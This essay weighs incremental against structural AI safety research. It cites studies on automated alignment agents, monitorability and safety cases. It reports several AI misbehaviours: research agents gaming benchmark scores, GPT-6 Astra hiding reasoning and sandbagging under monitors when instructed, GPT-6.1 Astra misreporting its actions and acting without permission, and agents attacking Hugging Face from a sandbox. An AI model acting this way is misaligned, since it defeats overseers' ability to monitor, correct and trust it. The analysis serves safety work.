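AI companies already pay for incremental work, which improves the training, testing and monitoring of existing kinds of AI system, because few people would buy a model that ignores its instructions. Certified controllers lack such customers. Structural approaches, such as plans based on world models, would change how people build or deploy AI systems so that safety follows from the design. Companies have less reason to pay for these approaches, and funders disagree about whether anyone else should.

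### Where the two sides disagree

The case for structural work starts with the limits of testing. Dalrymple thinks current techniques bring "incremental benefits" but can't be relied on to ensure safety, even in combination. One of his reasons is that users build deployed models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which creates far more situations than evaluators could try. Even a large sample of tests can also miss rare failures. If a model completed 54,000 test tasks without a particular failure, evaluators could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 18,000 on tasks of that kind. If the model then did ten million such tasks a day, it could still fail more than 500 times daily.

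Supporters of incremental work answer that it improves systems people already use, and that use reveals failures nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees trying out a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access. The company sees this as support for releasing systems gradually and learning from problems. But David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and has since resigned, thinks "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He wants safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI's fix worked because people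 noticed the failure and could still undo the damage, which may not be true of failures in more capable systems.

Repairs may also fail together as models become more capable. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1%. But if the model is capable enough to evade all of them in 2% of cases, they would fail together about 2% of the time, or 20 times as often. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal this, because each could still miss 10% overall.

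Fast feedback helps with that problem, because developers can test their safeguards together and fix them as models change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to break out of its training environment. These tests can find weaknesses that today's models can exploit, but the next model may find others.

The two sides also disagree about how researchers choose problems. In his 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth argued that most researchers had settled on problems that were easy to work on instead of those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. Defenders of incremental work can reply that tractable problems may be the only ones anyone can solve in time, and that researchers can use experiments to find their mistakes. Wentworth's criticism can also apply to structural work, since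 researchers may prefer easy theorems to the harder work of modelling people.

### What automated researchers can fix

The most impressive recent evidence for incremental work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which reports on teams of five AI agents doing alignment research, all powered by Claude Opus 4.8. Each team worked on one failure, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). An agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, checked the benchmark scores, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

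Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods reduced all ten alignment failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. These methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But at about $4 an hour each, a team of five agents running for 48 hours costs $960, excluding the training hardware, while one human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

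In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI systems can align their successors. But the capability gap between the two models was very small, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the 65% is the same score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise.

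All of this work needed a way to measure the failure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about ten percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

The experiment therefore shows that AI can cheaply reduce failures that people already know how to measure, but not whether it can do the same for failures that are new, very rare or hidden. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

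They did look for cheating and found it in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of those attempts produced a reported result. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots as the agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that shared weights and training could make AI agents' research errors more alike than those of human researchers, and that optimisation will leave mainly the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. People could then combine many individually convincing results into an overconfident judgement that a system is safe.

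### Better behaviour that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, supports both sides. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But its reasoning and actions gave monitors less reliable signs of unsafe behaviour. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing.

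OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors. They don't show that Astra evades monitors on its own, but they do make a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80 cases. If the same monitor flags Astra 40 times, Astra may have misbehaved 50 times and been caught at the same rate, or 100 times and been caught at half the rate. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so the first explanation is more likely, but the second becomes more plausible each time monitorability falls.

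A new design can also weaken a class of incremental methods at once. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

By December, OpenAI was proposing that developers agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing a limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on how well models can be monitored, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Its leaders also argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned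 system if its abilities far exceeded their understanding. OpenAI thus concedes much of the structural side's argument about the long run, but it proposes to respond with limits and evidence rather than a different kind of AI.

### A cancelled release and a demand for safety cases

In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest in internal tests than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision shows that tests can catch a model that has got worse, that a company will sometimes act on the results at a commercial cost, and that improvements in one model may not carry over to the next. But it isn't evidence that tests would catch a model that behaves well only during testing,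 because such a model would pass.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of them would be enough for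 sufficiently advanced AI.

A safety case is only as good as the evidence for its claims. In November, OpenAI arranged for four outside organisations to examine some of that evidence. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining claims, including the claim that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. The results for Astra make that claim harder to defend.

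Safety cases could also create demand for structural research. If a regulator required a developer to show that an AI system couldn't leave its training environment, a proof about the software confining the system would be valuable evidence. A red team's failure to find an escape would be weaker evidence, because a stronger model might find one.

### Start now or wait for cheaper research?

If dangerous AI is only two years away, a ten-year research programme will probably not help unless AI speeds it up enormously. Incremental work can produce something useful within months. AI may also soon make research much cheaper, which could be a reason to postpone the foundational work.

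Whether postponing makes sense depends on which parts of the work AI can speed up. Suppose a structural project needs two years of measurements, which AI can't speed up, and eight years of reasoning, which it can. Suppose also that in two years AI will make the reasoning five times faster, and that one team does the work one stage at a time.

| What the team does for the first two years | When the project is finished |
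|---|---|
| Waits | After 5.6 years |
| Starts on the reasoning | After 5.2 years |
| Takes the measurements | After 3.6 years |

Doing two years of measurements early brings the result forward by two years, while doing two years of reasoning early brings it forward by less than five months. Funders who expect cheap AI researchers should therefore pay now for work that takes time however clever the researchers are. For a power grid, that might mean recording faults through several winters and getting stakeholders to agree on acceptable risks. Funders could leave much of the search for proofs until later, since a small trusted program can check them.

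People can also prepare problems for AI by finding ways to measure success. The automated researchers made progress partly because benchmarks for deception and sycophancy already existed. A funder could pay for an equivalent test of world models, such as a collection of real systems with hidden records of what happened after an intervention. Automated researchers could then try many ways of learning the models, and people could see which ones predicted the results correctly.

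Waiting is also risky because the same cheap labour will speed up work on making AI more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly because good feedback is harder to get. Their agents could try 150 methods in two days because each took about half an hour to train. If a failure appeared only after the model had worked for three days, five agents would need about three months to try as many.

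People also need to be able to trust the AI systems that do research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AI could do much of the experimental work on supervising other AI systems, which would help people automate more alignment research later. It also considers the danger that some of these AI researchers might be scheming. Incremental work is therefore partly an investment in structural work, including ARIA's programme, which now relies on general-purpose AI systems.

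### The same argument about interpretability

Researchers who study what happens inside neural networks have had a similar dispute. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start with a safety problem, choose a task that lets them measure progress, and use the simplest method that works. They made the change partly because they were disappointed with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for dividing a network's activity into readable features.

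Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that a real understanding of networks should generalise better than methods that merely work on current tasks, and that ambitious research can get good feedback too. For example, researchers can measure how small a circuit inside a network is and how faithfully it reproduces the network's behaviour. Gao and others have trained networks in which most weights are zero, which makes circuits easier to find.

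Astra gives both sides a problem to work on. OpenAI itself concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. A pragmatic tool might provide one within a year but stop working when the architecture changes, while a deeper theory might last longer, if anybody finds it in time. Even then, understanding part of a network may not be enough to predict its behaviour, as with the street map inside the taxi network.

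### People as well as money

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Besides using grant money, a structural project can therefore take a researcher away from improving the safety of a widely used model.

How much incremental work loses when a structural project hires someone depends on who the person is. A mathematician who specialises in category theory might contribute a lot to a modelling language and very little to a test for jailbreaks, so moving that person to incremental work would lose more than it gained. Incremental work loses more when the project hires an experienced machine learning engineer, since AI companies and safety groups both need such people.

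Automation may change this calculation. Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams of agents a human researcher's idea to start from and let 30 other teams choose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. If that result holds up, adding another person to suggest fixes for a failure that has good benchmarks would help little. That person could do more by looking for failures nobody can measure yet, auditing specifications or working on a neglected structural problem. The success of incremental methods might then justify spending more money on computing for them and less human time on the parts AI can do.

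### World models can make agents more capable

Structural research can also increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. An agent with an accurate world model can test plans before acting, so it makes fewer mistakes in reaching its goal. In Rodionov's experiments, the version that had to keep a checked model of each game was one of the best players. A power grid model good enough to prove a controller safe might also help an attacker choose which lines to disable.

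ARIA's decision to make its tools open source is easier to justify for a proof checker than for a trained system that discovers how power grids fail. Ammann suggests ways for outsiders to check a certificate without seeing sensitive information. That would keep a grid model away from attackers, but it would also stop outsiders from auditing the model, and an error in the model could make the proof worthless.

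Incremental work has a similar side effect, because a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to everyone, including people who want to misuse it. A funder has to judge how much a project would add to what companies are already building. A general method for learning world models from raw data could add a great deal, while a verified component for one medical device probably wouldn't.

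### Formal guarantees as one layer

Most spending on AI safety should probably go to incremental work for now, because people are already using the systems and many of the failures are fixable. But independent funders need not spend most of their own money on it, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to pay for better-behaved models and weaker ones to pay for outside audits or proofs. As in the earlier example of dividing 100 units of money, the best use of a funder's money is wherever the next unit would add most after everyone else has spent theirs.

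Verified containment looks like a good use of some of that money. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But it still relies heavily on isolation during training, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. A formally verified sandbox would strengthen that isolation without any need for proofs about the neural network inside. Ammann points out that verified components from DARPA's HACMS programme, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

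This kind of layer is most valuable if it fails for different reasons from the others. In the earlier example, about 2% of dangerous actions got past all three safeguards because the model could sometimes outwit them all at once. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave that figure at about 2%, but one that missed 10% of dangerous actions independently of the others would cut it to about 0.2%. Verified software could come close to that independence, because a cleverer model can't make a valid proof false. The model could still exploit something the proof left out, such as a hardware fault.

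The specification could also be wrong. In the forum discussion *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter recalls that aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. The engineers had measured reliability in many ways, including formal verification, but outside human factors researchers had to explain how pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing.

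Containment also becomes less useful when people start using an AI system for ordinary work. If the system has to send emails, the sandbox must let them out. A proof can show that the emails go only to approved addresses, but developers still have to rely on training and monitoring to prevent the system from deceiving the people who read them.
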